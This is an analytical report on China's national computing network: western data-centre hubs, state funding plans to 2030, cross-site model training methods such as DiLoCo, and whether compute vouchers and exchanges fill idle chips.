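
Inner Mongolia is well suited to data centres. Green electricity costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and outside air can cool the servers for nearly ten months of the year. Xinhua reports that latency to Beijing is no more than 5 milliseconds. Hohhot, the regional capital, is about 400 kilometres from Beijing, so a signal needs around 2 milliseconds each way even on a perfectly straight cable.

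Hohhot had more than 125 EFLOPS of computing power by the end of 2025, 96 percent of it for AI, according to Lian. That AI capacity is about 7.5 percent of the official national total for AI. CCTV reported in autumn 2026 that large-scale construction was under way on 26 computing centres in the nearby Horinger area.

By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in the region, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan (about $29 billion). Xinhua doesn't make clear whether they have already spent this money. The data administration had counted only 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment across all eight hubs by June 2024. The later figure may include commitments or a wider range of spending, or investment may have risen very fast.

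The cheap power is worth less to small customers because data lines are expensive. A chip as fast as an H100 uses perhaps 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, so its electricity costs about 4,600 yuan a year at Inner Mongolia's price. At the price Hanso gives, a one-gigabit line costs 1.9 million yuan a year, as much as the electricity for more than 400 such chips. Line prices may have fallen since 2025, and a route to nearby Beijing may cost less. But while a company with tens of thousands of chips can spread the cost of its connections, a start-up renting fifty would spend far more on the line than it saved on power.

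Inner Mongolia is therefore strong evidence that companies will move to a western hub when it suits them, but weaker evidence that state planning can create demand elsewhere. In Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei, which have cheap power but are much farther from the largest cities, customers were using only 34 to 41 percent of rack space, according to the telecom association's 2025 findings. The winter construction in Zhongwei suggests demand there has since improved.

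### The Zhengzhou supercomputing node

Zhengzhou, a city in central China outside the eight hubs, is the clearest reported example of computing jobs moving between cities. It hosts the core node of the national supercomputing internet, a network through which researchers and companies rent supercomputers and AI chips. The node began trial operation on 5 February 2026 with more than 30,000 Chinese-made AI accelerators and had 60,000 by 14 April, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026).

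The reports do not give the chip model. If each accelerator matched the average Chinese chip in ChinaTalk's count, the node would have about 22,000 H100e, a little over 1 percent of the country's AI compute. That is large for scientific research but small compared with the fleets of the leading AI companies.

Users in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen send data to Zhengzhou and get the results back over the network. One customer is a small Beijing company that produces frequent, detailed weather forecasts. A laboratory in Zhengzhou uses the network to design antibody drugs, which requires both physical simulation and a large AI model. 环球网 reports that the network can cut a month of calculation to a week. Jobs like these suit remote scheduling because scientists can submit them and wait for the results.

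Cao Zhiguang, a vice president at a Henan subsidiary of the supercomputer maker Sugon, told Xinhua that scheduling had raised utilisation across the network from under 50 percent to full load. If true, this would be the best evidence yet that pooling puts idle machines to work. But Cao's company has an interest in the project's success, and Xinhua's report does not define utilisation or give the dates of the comparison. The network may also have reached full load only briefly, or because demand rose. Cao's claim shows that operators use the network, but not how much scheduling helped.

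### Money and targets for 2030

The five-year, 2 trillion yuan draft plan that surfaced in June 2026 would put far more state money into the network. The aim is to join the country's scattered facilities into one network by 2028. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips, if they can make enough. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reports that the money would come mainly from state investment funds and government debt, including very long-term special bonds. Bank loans and private capital would supplement it. With work on the power grid included, the total could reach at least 5 trillion yuan.

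According to Bloomberg's sources, the 2 trillion yuan excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Trivium China traces the figure to a January 2025 projection of total investment. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the draft does more than repeat that projection, because a state-funded programme of the same size would be a much bigger commitment.

The government does not appear to have adopted the draft. Bloomberg's sources said it was still in early discussions and could change. In July the State Council, China's cabinet, heard a report on planning the six networks, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). The council took up the computing network again in September. Yicai reported that an October plan for national digital development called for faster construction, and the three-agency plan followed in November. The published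 summaries from September to November mention neither a 2 trillion yuan budget nor an 80 percent quota.

The 2028 deadline is a smaller change than TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* suggests when it describes the deadline as bringing forward a 2030 target. The ministry's interconnection plan already aimed to link most public compute by 2028, and the data administration had set 2029 as the target for completing the main data infrastructure. It remains unclear how private data centres would fit into the unified network.

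Officials have since announced two other sums. On 31 July the NDRC said it expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from enterprises, which can include state companies such as China Mobile as well as private ones. In September the industry ministry's own five-year plan projected 3.8 trillion yuan for all information infrastructure by the end of 2030, China Daily reported.

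| Sum | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan | State-led data centres, excluding private firms' spending | Draft reported by Bloomberg in June 2026 |
| 4 trillion yuan | New direct investment in computing networks, 2026–30 | NDRC forecast, July 2026 |
| 3.8 trillion yuan | All information infrastructure, cumulative to 2030 | Industry ministry plan, September 2026 |

These sums overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. They must also be based on different definitions, because the NDRC expects a larger sum for computing alone than the ministry expects for all information infrastructure. The ministry may be counting only the industries it regulates, or the NDRC may be including power supply and buildings.

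China had 2,592 EFLOPS of computing power in September 2026, and the ministry's target is 9,800 by the end of 2030. Meeting it requires growth of about 37 percent a year, far below the 146 percent reported for the twelve months to September 2026. China would have to add about 1,700 EFLOPS a year, only slightly more than the official count rose over those twelve months.

There looks to be enough money to meet the target. Guizhou's figures imply a price of roughly $31,000 per H100e. At that price, the whole increase from the end of 2025 would cost around 1.75 trillion yuan, less than even the draft plan's total. The price may not hold, and old chips will need replacing, but meeting the target depends more on getting the chips than on finding the money.

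## Can scattered data centres train one model together?

Chips spread across the country can train one model together. The largest run reported by Chinese researchers used about 10,000 AI chips across nine clusters and lost only about 6 percent of its time to communication. But each cluster set aside hundreds or thousands of chips for the job, which is very different from collecting spare machines one rack at a time.

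Most computing jobs fit at a single site, so they don't require distant data centres to work together. One company's chatbot traffic can go to Ningxia and another's fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model with the company's own data) can go to Guizhou, without the two sites exchanging any data.

### Why is one training run hard to split?

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model may have a trillion of them. In the simplest arrangement, every site holds a full copy of the model and works on a different share of the training data. Each training step has three parts:

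1. Each site runs a batch of data through its copy and calculates an update, meaning how much to change each parameter.
2. All the sites exchange their updates and average them.
3. Each site applies the average, which makes the copies identical again, and the next step begins.

The average needs every update, so the slowest chips or the slowest link set the pace for the whole run.

An update to a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would be 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and would take 40 seconds to cross a link of 400 gigabits per second (Gbps). If the chips calculate for 20 seconds in each step and then wait for the update, they are idle two-thirds of the time. Exchanging updates once every 500 steps would cut the average delay to 0.08 seconds per step.

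| Link speed | Time for one 2-terabyte update | Average per step, with one exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 4.4 hours | 32 seconds |
| 10 Gbps | 27 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| 100 Gbps | 2.7 minutes | 0.32 seconds |
| 400 Gbps | 40 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 57,600 Gbps | 0.3 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |

A 1 Gbps line is impractical for a model this large, even with rare exchanges. Internet2's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes a real link as fast as the fastest in the table, a dedicated connection between two data centres 300 km apart.

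Large US companies have used this kind of bandwidth to train across sites. Lockwood writes in *Multicluster training* that Google trained Gemini at several sites and OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Microsoft says the network between its AI data centres can carry up to 400,000 Gbps.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is a method from Google DeepMind for sites with slower links. Each site trains its own copy for many steps, perhaps 500, without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences:

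Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here M is the number of sites, θ_start is the shared set of parameters at the last exchange, and θ_m is site m's current set. The sites adjust the shared parameters using Δ and the direction of earlier adjustments, then start the next round from the result.

With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic falls by a factor of 500, but each exchange still comes in one burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads the traffic out by sending different fragments of the model at different steps while the chips keep working. In both versions, fast sites still wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that wait. A coordinator on ordinary processors waits briefly, then merges whatever updates have arrived. A site that breaks down can rejoin later.

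*Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement (Douillard, 2026), reports that this method cut the required bandwidth from 198 Gbps to 0.84 Gbps in a simulation with eight data centres. In real training runs, the models averaged 64.1 percent on benchmark tests, compared with 64.4 percent with conventional training. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. These models are small by current standards, and the paper directly compares the two approaches only on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

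Less frequent exchanges can make a model worse because the copies drift apart. Douillard and colleagues found that the changes from different sites point in almost unrelated directions. Averaging M such changes produces a change only about 1/√M as long, or roughly a third as long with eight sites, so the team averages lengths and directions separately. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also treats poorer merging as a drawback of lower traffic.

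Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Di-PS*, measured that loss in accuracy with a 14-billion-parameter model on 16 small clusters. The model scored 77.1 percent on MMLU, a general knowledge test, when the clusters exchanged updates at every step. It scored 73.4 percent with DiLoCo and 76.1 percent with the team's own method, so better merging recovered most of the loss.

### Ten thousand chips in nine clusters

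The same team, mainly from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the military's National University of Defense Technology, then used its method for a much larger run. Over 33 days it trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens, using up to 10,112 chips in nine clusters. The links ran at only 10 to 25 Gbps. About every two hours, each cluster exchanged parameters with a group of 16 ordinary servers, which discarded any updates that looked abnormal and merged the rest. The exchanges and merging took about 6 percent of the time. One newly built cluster failed 31 times, but the others kept training.

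Making the clusters wait for each other would have wasted a lot of computing time, because the fastest chips had more than twice the rated speed of the slowest. In a smaller test with 16 unequal clusters, Li and colleagues found that ordinary DiLoCo ran fastest with 12 of them. Adding the four slowest reduced total output.

The nine clusters had a combined peak speed of about 3.3 EFLOPS, or 3,300 H100e. That is a fifth of the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3, and about 0.13 percent of China's official AI compute in September 2026. The run needed about 1.4 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token. At peak speed, the clusters could have done nearly seven times that number in 33 days.

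The run therefore achieved about 15 percent of its theoretical maximum, while Meta got 38 to 41 percent from its cluster. Clusters joined and left during the Chinese run, which probably explains much of the difference. Even so, adding up the peak speeds of pooled machines can greatly overstate how much training they will do.

The finished model beat Meta's Llama 3.1-70B on all seven tests that the team reports, but trailed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on five of them despite being larger. Both of those models date from 2024. The run shows that the method works with thousands of chips, but it is weak evidence that scattered clusters could produce a leading model in 2026.

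### Long-distance trials

Chinese telecom companies have also tried to synchronise distant sites with very fast links. China Telecom trained a 177-billion-parameter model with 1,024 chips over 500 km of fibre, at 97 to 99 percent of the speed of a single data centre, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. The fibre looped between Beijing and neighbouring Tianjin, so the sites were much closer together than 500 km. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 3 percent loss in performance with 1,024 chips in two data centres 120 km apart. Its authors work for China Telecom and Huawei, and the two trials may have used the same machines.

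China Telecom's 500 km link carried 3,200 Gbps. At the price Hanso gives for a 1 Gbps line, that much bandwidth would cost about 510 million yuan a month. China Telecom owns its fibre, and a large customer would pay far less per gigabit, but the owner of a few hundred spare chips could not afford to copy the trial.

The longest-distance claim comes from the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), a state test network also known as the Future Network Test Facility. It has more than 55,000 km of fibre in 40 cities and formally opened in December 2025, according to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025). CENI can reserve bandwidth for a particular job. In a demonstration reported by Science and Technology Daily, competing traffic cut an ordinary connection from about 42 Gbps to less than 1 Gbps, while a reserved one stayed at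 about 50 Gbps.

CENI's best-known result is less impressive than it sounds. The network moved 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei in 1.6 hours, which officials compared with 699 days over the traditional internet. Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km* puts the speed at close to 100 Gbps. A transfer lasting 699 days would run at less than 0.01 Gbps, which is slow even for home broadband.

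Liu Yunjie, who leads the project, said that training a model with around 100 billion parameters across sites takes more than 500,000 steps, each lasting about 16 seconds on CENI. That comes to about three months. Science and Technology Daily also reported that computing pooled over 2,000 km could be 98 percent as efficient as a single data centre.

The 98 percent figure probably comes from a very small test. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 et al., 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, reports the same efficiency over the same distance. The test used 24 H20s, which together have a lower peak speed than four H100s. The team divided a 101-billion-parameter model by layers, the successive stages of its calculation. One site computed the first layers and sent its intermediate results to the other, which needs much less bandwidth than exchanging full updates.

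| Set-up | Time per step | Speed relative to one site |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 60.7 seconds | 100% |
| Two sites, more than 2,000 km of fibre | 68.4 seconds | 89% |
| Two sites, calculating and communicating at the same time | 64.4 seconds | 94% |
| Two sites, with a larger batch of data per step | 214.8 seconds | 98% (one site took 210.4 seconds) |
| Two sites, with competing traffic | 171.1 seconds | 35% |
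| Two sites, with competing traffic and reserved bandwidth | 70.2 seconds | 86% |
| Two sites, on a 0.4 Gbps link | 185.3 seconds | 33% |

The test reached 98 percent only after the team gave the chips more than four times as much data per step, so that they did more calculation for each exchange of data. The slowness of the 24 chips also helped, because each step took at least a minute. Thousands of faster chips would finish the same work much sooner, leaving less time to hide the communication delay. The test is good evidence that reserved bandwidth protects a run from other traffic, but it provides little evidence on whether a leading model could be trained over 2,000 km.

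### Mixed chips and separate owners

The sites in a national network also have different chips. 周 and colleagues describe China's advanced AI compute as scarce, mixed and scattered, and point out that Chinese chipmakers follow several designs.

A training run on mixed chips has to divide the work unevenly. Suppose a model has 60 layers and one group of chips is twice as fast as another. If each group takes 30 layers, the fast group is idle half the time. Giving the fast group 40 layers and the slow group 20 balances the load, but only if the fast chips have enough memory for 40.

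Software also makes it harder to combine different chips. *H2*, a 2025 paper on training with more than 1,000 chips from several makers, lists differences in hardware, software, basic routines and communication libraries. Engineers have to port code written for Nvidia chips before it will run on Huawei's. The chips may also support different number formats, so a mixed run may have to use 16-bit arithmetic throughout and lose the extra speed that some of its chips have at 8 bits.

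Researchers have made progress on all of this, mostly in small tests. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports up to 98 percent of the speed of an all-Nvidia system on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. *HAPMoE* (2026) describes software that plans how to divide work among Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. *ETH* (2026) covers a mix of three versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B, which also differ in speed and memory. In the Purple Mountain test, adding chips from the Chinese maker Iluvatar to the 24 H20s shortened each step from 60.7 to 54.5 seconds.

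Efficiency can fall as mixed systems grow. In *HetCCL* (2026), one Nvidia server paired with one from another maker took 7.6 percent longer per step than two Nvidia servers. A mixed group of four servers produced 56 percent more output than the two Nvidia servers, and a group of eight produced at most 51 percent more than the group of four. The group of eight therefore had four times as many servers as the Nvidia pair but at most 2.4 times the output.

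DiLoCo and its successors avoid much of this trouble, because each site can run its own copy of the model on its own chips and software and share only parameters. Google used this approach to mix two generations of its own AI chips. Merging each update as soon as it arrived lowered the average score on text tests from 54.4 to 51.4 percent, but adding the short grace period raised it to 55.3 percent.

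The drawback is that every site must hold the whole model in memory. Li and colleagues put the memory needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model at 1,600 gigabytes, including the extra values stored during training. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, the total memory of 200 H100s. Training it at a useful speed would take many more chips, so a centre with a few dozen could not take part.

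A training run split across sites needs chips at all of them at once, but each owner has its own queue, and faster links cannot solve that. 周 and colleagues simulated a case in which another user took the chips at one site just after the scheduler had offered them to the job. The job could start only after it displaced that user's work. A commercial owner would need a strong reason to allow this, such as a high price or a government order.

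### What can a national network pool now?

Inference is the easiest work to pool, if users can tolerate the delay and each site can hold the model. Generating training data is also easy to pool, since each site can run a finished model and send back the text. A billion tokens of text take up only a few gigabytes, so even a 1 Gbps line can carry them in under a minute.

Fine-tuning and small experiments also suit the network because each job usually fits inside one data centre. 周 and colleagues expect a typical company to need a few dozen chips for about three days, and not to care where the chips are. According to research that Li and colleagues cite, more than 98 percent of jobs involving large language models use fewer than 100 chips. Their share of computing time may be smaller, because a single large training run can use more of it than thousands of small jobs.

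Training a leading model from scratch still requires one large site, or a few large sites joined by very fast links. 周 and colleagues, who want to build a national pool, say that customers for such runs try to keep everything in one building. If they must split a run, they use at most three centres, preferably in the same city and with the same chips, and would rather move the servers closer together than train over a long distance.

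The nine-cluster run suggests that China could also combine clusters of a thousand chips or more over ordinary links, with some loss of efficiency. Small centres could still help the leading labs by taking over inference and experiments, which would free the labs' large clusters for training. For training, Beijing would gain more by putting new chips in a few big clusters than by linking hundreds of small ones.

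## Do vouchers and computing exchanges put idle capacity to work?

Vouchers and computing exchanges have probably put some idle chips to work, but the surge in demand since 2024 seems to have put far more to work. Shanghai's entire annual budget for compute vouchers would help rent only about 1 percent of China's AI compute. Exchange operators publish how many machines and customers they have connected, but they disclose very little about how much compute they sell.

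### Why did so many data centres stand empty?

In 2023, AI data centres attracted many people with no experience of running them. MIT Technology Review (2025) describes a property contractor, Xiao Li, who became a data-centre project manager that year. Traders in his circle boasted of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips, and a single H100 could sell for up to 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on the black market. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* reports that local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, and that over 150 went into operation.

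Many of the new data centres found few customers. The most quoted figure is that up to 80 percent of the new compute was unused. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) traces this second-hand figure to Chinese news outlets cited by MIT Technology Review. "Up to" also makes it a worst case, not an average. Xataka On's *The AI Infrastructure Boom Is Starting to Crack* cites the same MIT Technology Review article for a lower figure of over half. It is also unclear whether "unused" chips had no customer or had a customer who wasn't running anything.

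Use that low would ruin most owners. The global rent for an H100 fell as low as $1.70 an hour in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At that rate, before counting the server, the building and the electricity, a $28,000 chip takes nearly two years to earn back its price if rented constantly, and more than nine years if rented a fifth of the time.

Local officials had reasons to build anyway. A new data centre counts as investment as soon as work starts, which helps an official's record, while the shortage of customers appears later and falls on the operator. Xataka On reports that many of those operators had little technical or market experience. Some of the buildings also became outdated quickly. In Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026), workers at a new site in Zhongwei say that server halls used to be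 about 5 metres high and are now about 7.5, partly because AI servers need more than 200 times as many optical fibres as traditional ones.

Demand then moved from training to inference. In an April 2026 report on AI computing services, CAICT expects inference to grow from under 30 percent of demand to over 70 percent. It cites an IDC forecast that inference would pass 70 percent in China as early as 2025. EMARKETER argues that the shift hurt remote sites because they are too far from users for quick responses. Distance can't be the whole explanation, since chatbot users hardly notice the extra delay. The wrong chips and weak operators probably mattered more.

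### How full are they in 2026?

Compute is now scarce for the leading companies. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that the company had never had quite enough. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, mainly because it could not buy the chips it wanted. A senior vice president of Moore Threads, which makes chips and so has a commercial interest in the claim, also described compute as in short supply (Yang, 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*).

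The growth in demand may not have filled the empty data centres, because it is extremely concentrated. ByteDance's Doubao model processed more than 120 trillion of the country's roughly 140 trillion daily tokens in March 2026, according to figures that CAICT repeats. ByteDance runs its models on large clusters that it owns or rents. A small state-backed centre gains from this growth only if it has something ByteDance wants, or if smaller customers come to it because the big clouds are full.

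Dagong, a Chinese credit rating agency, wrote in June 2026 that temporary shortages coexisted with long-term idleness. It blamed low utilisation, the difficulty of managing different chips, and capacity in the wrong regions. There appears to be no recent utilisation figure for state-backed AI centres as a group. The ministry's figure of 71.4 percent for June 2026 covers racks of every kind and owner.

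Rents give a better clue. SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) reports that an operator near Shanghai was offering a server with eight Huawei 910B chips for 13,500 yuan a month in July 2026, or 2.34 yuan ($0.34) per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis puts a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up almost 40 percent in five months. If a 910B is as fast as the average Chinese chip in ChinaTalk's count, 0.37 H100e, it costs about $0.93 per H100e-hour, or 40 percent of the Nvidia price for the same peak speed. The comparison is rough because one figure is a Chinese quote and the other a global contract price, but a gap this wide suggests that the shortage is of particular chips, while others are hard to rent out.

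### How does a voucher work?

A compute voucher pays part of a company's bill for rented chips. In guidance that followed a December 2023 meeting, the NDRC encouraged local governments to issue them, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. Press reports in 2024 listed at least 17 cities offering them, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. Some governments offered more, including Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, which offered up to 8 million yuan ($1.1 million).

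Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the capital, runs a typical scheme with a budget of 100 million yuan a year. Beijing E-Town's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), the guide for applicants, sets out the process for the first half of 2026:

1. A company that operates in the zone rents AI chips from a supplier it has no ties to. It uses them to train or run models, and pays the bill.
2. After the half-year ends, it applies online with the contract, tax invoices, proof of payment and a statement of the compute it used, stamped by the supplier.
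3. Officials check the papers, experts review the application, and an outside auditor examines the accounts.
4. The zone publishes the list of successful applicants and pays them if nobody objects.

The company gets back up to 30 percent of what it spent on the chips, capped at 20 million yuan a year. Spending on storage, networking and security doesn't count. Officials call this a voucher, but it works as a rebate. Applications opened on 31 August, so a company that paid rent in January had to wait at least eight months for the money. The wait is awkward for start-ups short of cash, which most need the help.

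Shenzhen's "training voucher" works more like a discount. The customer signs a contract, applies for a voucher, hands it to the supplier as part payment and pays the rest. The supplier then redeems the voucher with the city, under rules in the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026), so the supplier waits for the subsidy instead of the customer.

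| | Beijing (city-wide) | Shanghai | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rent covered | 10 to 50 percent, depending on the project | Up to 30 percent, or up to 100 percent for one year for young, small firms | Up to 50 percent, or 60 percent for firms under a year old |
| Limit per user | 300,000 to 30 million yuan | No general limit in the 2025 measures | 10 million yuan a year |
| Who qualifies | Research institutes, large industrial projects, open-source projects and newly registered models | Organisations in the city that develop or apply large models and AI agents | Firms, universities and institutes that spend at least 500,000 yuan a year |
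| How the money arrives | After use | After use, in four rounds a year | Taken off the bill, then redeemed by the supplier |

None of the three cities requires users to rent Chinese chips. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) comes with a sample audit form that lists Nvidia's A100 and H100 next to Huawei's 910B. Shanghai evidently expects to subsidise the rental of chips that US rules bar from sale to China. The city's 2025 measures support domestic hardware separately, by paying up to 10 percent of the cost of building data centres with Chinese technology.

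Beijing comes closest to restricting which chips the subsidy covers. The city's 2026 rules exclude equipment that state agencies have declared a security risk or advised against using. The rules name no chips, but an official warning about a foreign chip would be enough to exclude it from the subsidy.

Shenzhen's rules for suppliers could matter more to idle data centres. According to the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau, a supplier must offer at least 300 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision and keep usage logs to accept vouchers. That much computing power takes about 300 H100s or 800 average Chinese chips. The smallest centres, which have the most trouble finding customers, can't take part on their own.

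Since then, many cities have added model vouchers, which subsidise the use of finished models instead of chip rental. E-Town's standard voucher covers up to half the bill, capped at 5 million yuan, and only for models registered with China's internet regulator, according to Beijing E-Town. In July 2026, the zone opened a platform that deducts the subsidy at purchase and covers up to 65 percent (Beijing E-Town, 2026).

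Model vouchers make AI cheaper for small firms with no engineers, but they are a poor way to fill idle data centres because the company that owns the model decides where it runs. If a restaurant chain spends its voucher on a popular chatbot, the work will probably go to a big cloud company whose chips are already busy.

### When does a voucher add use?

The effect of a voucher depends on whether suitable chips are idle. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips and rents out 300 of them at 10 yuan per chip-hour. A start-up would rent another 100 at 7 yuan but not at 10. With a 30 percent voucher it pays 7, so the number of chips in use rises to 400. The city spends 300 yuan an hour, or 3 yuan for each extra chip-hour.

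Vouchers also go to customers who would have paid the full price. If half the subsidised hours would have been bought anyway, each extra chip-hour costs the city 6 yuan. When the subsidy covers the whole rent, as Shanghai allows for some young firms, users have little reason to consider whether a job is worth running. Utilisation would rise, but some of the work might have no value.

An owner with idle chips could also cut the price. An H100 with its cooling uses about 0.5 yuan of electricity an hour at Inner Mongolia's rates, and perhaps 1 yuan where power costs twice as much. Huawei's 910B rents for 2.34 yuan an hour, so its owner could take off more than a yuan and still cover the power bill, while a 30 percent voucher takes off 0.7 yuan. If chips are idle at these rents, price is probably not the main obstacle, and a small discount won't make incompatible software run on them.

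If customers have already rented all 1,000 chips at 10 yuan and others are waiting, vouchers can't increase use. If every customer has a voucher, those who were willing to pay 10 yuan can now offer 14.3, since the city covers 30 percent of that. Rents rise towards 14.3 yuan, customers pay about what they paid before, and the owner keeps the subsidy. If only start-ups have vouchers, they can outbid other firms, so the vouchers change who gets the chips, which may be what the city wants. Higher rents would also normally lead owners to add chips, but Tencent's experience suggests that owners can't always get more chips, even with more money.

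China has idle 910Bs and a shortage of H100s at the same time. Vouchers for 910Bs can increase their use, while vouchers for H100s mostly raise rental prices or shift chips between customers. Shanghai's scheme treats the two alike. A city that mainly wanted to fill idle machines would limit vouchers to the chips in surplus, or cover a larger share of the cost of using them and help pay for adapting software.

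The sums are also small. Shanghai budgeted 600 million yuan for compute vouchers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). At a 30 percent subsidy, that supports 2 billion yuan of rent. This would pay for about 14,000 H100s for a year at SemiAnalysis's March price, or about 98,000 Huawei 910Bs (roughly 36,000 H100e) at the rent SMM reports. That is between 0.5 and 1.4 percent of China's official AI compute in September 2026.

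The vouchers look more significant within the city. GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026) puts the compute available through Shanghai's scheduling platform at 140,000 PFLOPS, so the vouchers could pay to rent 10 to 25 percent of it. The 1 billion yuan in the title is probably the total for three kinds of voucher, because the 2025 measures also set aside 300 million yuan for models and 100 million for training data.

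### How do computing exchanges work?

A voucher helps a customer pay, but the customer still has to find the machines. A computing exchange is meant to solve that problem in four steps.

The owner first lists its machines. A 2026 call for partners issued by Shanghai's data bureau requires suppliers to connect to the city's platforms, report the type and amount of compute they have, and promise steady service to local users, normally for at least a year. The machines' standard code, which CAICT compares to a web address, lets other platforms find them.

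Sellers usually price computing power by the card-hour, meaning one AI chip for one hour, though some charge by the token or by the finished job. CAICT describes video-rendering services that sell prepaid "compute beans" and deduct some for each job, so the customer doesn't need to know which chip did the work.

Matching can be as simple as a customer choosing a server from a list. Hubei's platform also lets a customer submit a whole task and say whether cost, speed, security, network delay or green power matters most. The platform's scheduling engine then picks the machines.

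At settlement, the seller bills for what the customer used, which requires a reliable meter. A sample form for Shanghai's vouchers shows how officials check rented time against used time. In the example, a company rents 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, and its logs show 10,190 chip-days of work, or 88 percent of the rented time. Inspectors can ask to see any listed job in the logs. Suppliers can also file voucher claims for their customers through the city's platform, which gives both sides a reason to use it.

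Officials and brokers also talk of computing "supermarkets" and "banks". The securities firm GF Securities, quoted by 环球网, describes a supermarket as an online shop that gathers compute from many owners and helps buyers and sellers make deals. Owners deposit spare capacity with a bank, which lends it to others who need it at different times. Both can earn commissions, rent and fees for extra services.

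A computing bank cannot store chip time the way an ordinary bank stores money, because any hour a chip sits idle is lost. It can return a deposit only as time on somebody else's chips, and in a shortage every depositor may want that time at once.

### Why is compute harder to trade than electricity?

Chinese officials want people to be able to use compute as easily as they flip a light switch, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). But compute is less interchangeable than electricity, because an hour on a Huawei chip is a different product from an hour on an Nvidia chip, even if both have the same peak speed. Moving a model between different makers' chips can mean rewriting a great deal of code, which CAICT lists first among the industry's problems.

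Adapting software for a small job can cost more than cheaper chips save, which keeps buyers away from them. A typical company might need the equivalent of 50 H100s for three days, or 3,600 H100e-hours. At the rents above, Huawei chips would save it about $1.40 per H100e-hour, or $5,000 in total. A few weeks of an engineer's time to adapt the software could cost more than that. A large company can adapt its software once and save money for years, but it is also more likely to have its own machines. The small customers that exchanges hope to attract therefore gain the least from switching.

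Even the same chip can have several prices. SMM found 910B servers at the equivalent of 2.34, 2.61 and 3.82 yuan per chip-hour in the same month. The highest was a public list price before discounts. Contract length, the network between servers and the quality of support can all differ, so a buyer can't simply take the cheapest offer.

Nvidia has an easier task than the Chinese exchanges because all the chips on its marketplace run its own software. The marketplace, DGX Cloud Lepton, launched in May 2025 and matches developers with tens of thousands of Nvidia chips at different cloud companies. The shared software means a job can move from one cloud to another with much less work, though CAICT points out that the arrangement also ties customers more closely to Nvidia. Chinese exchanges have to make several rival kinds of chip look alike to the buyer, and the tools for doing so are still under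 development.

### How much compute do the exchanges sell?

Xinhua reports that the national platform has over 10,000 business users and over 200 providers. These figures count accounts rather than sales, so a company that registered once and never came back counts the same as one that rents a thousand chips. The number of card-hours sold and the share of them on previously idle machines would be much better evidence, but there appears to be no published national figure for either.

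The best available figure for volume is from the national supercomputing internet, whose core node is in Zhengzhou. According to 环球网, the network supplied 10 billion core-hours in 2024, and utilisation at its member centres rose by an average of 40 percent. A core is one of the many units in a processor, and 10 billion core-hours would keep about 1.1 million cores busy all year, or around 18,000 servers with 64 cores each. The average customer used about three centres, which suggests that customers shop around.

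That is real trade, but core-hours usually measure ordinary processors, so the figure reveals little about AI chips. The 40 percent rise is also ambiguous. A centre that started at 40 percent utilisation would end at 56 percent if the rise was proportional, or at 80 percent if it was in percentage points. Cao Zhennan, the official who explained the figures, works at the state research centre for high-performance computers and has an interest in the network's success.

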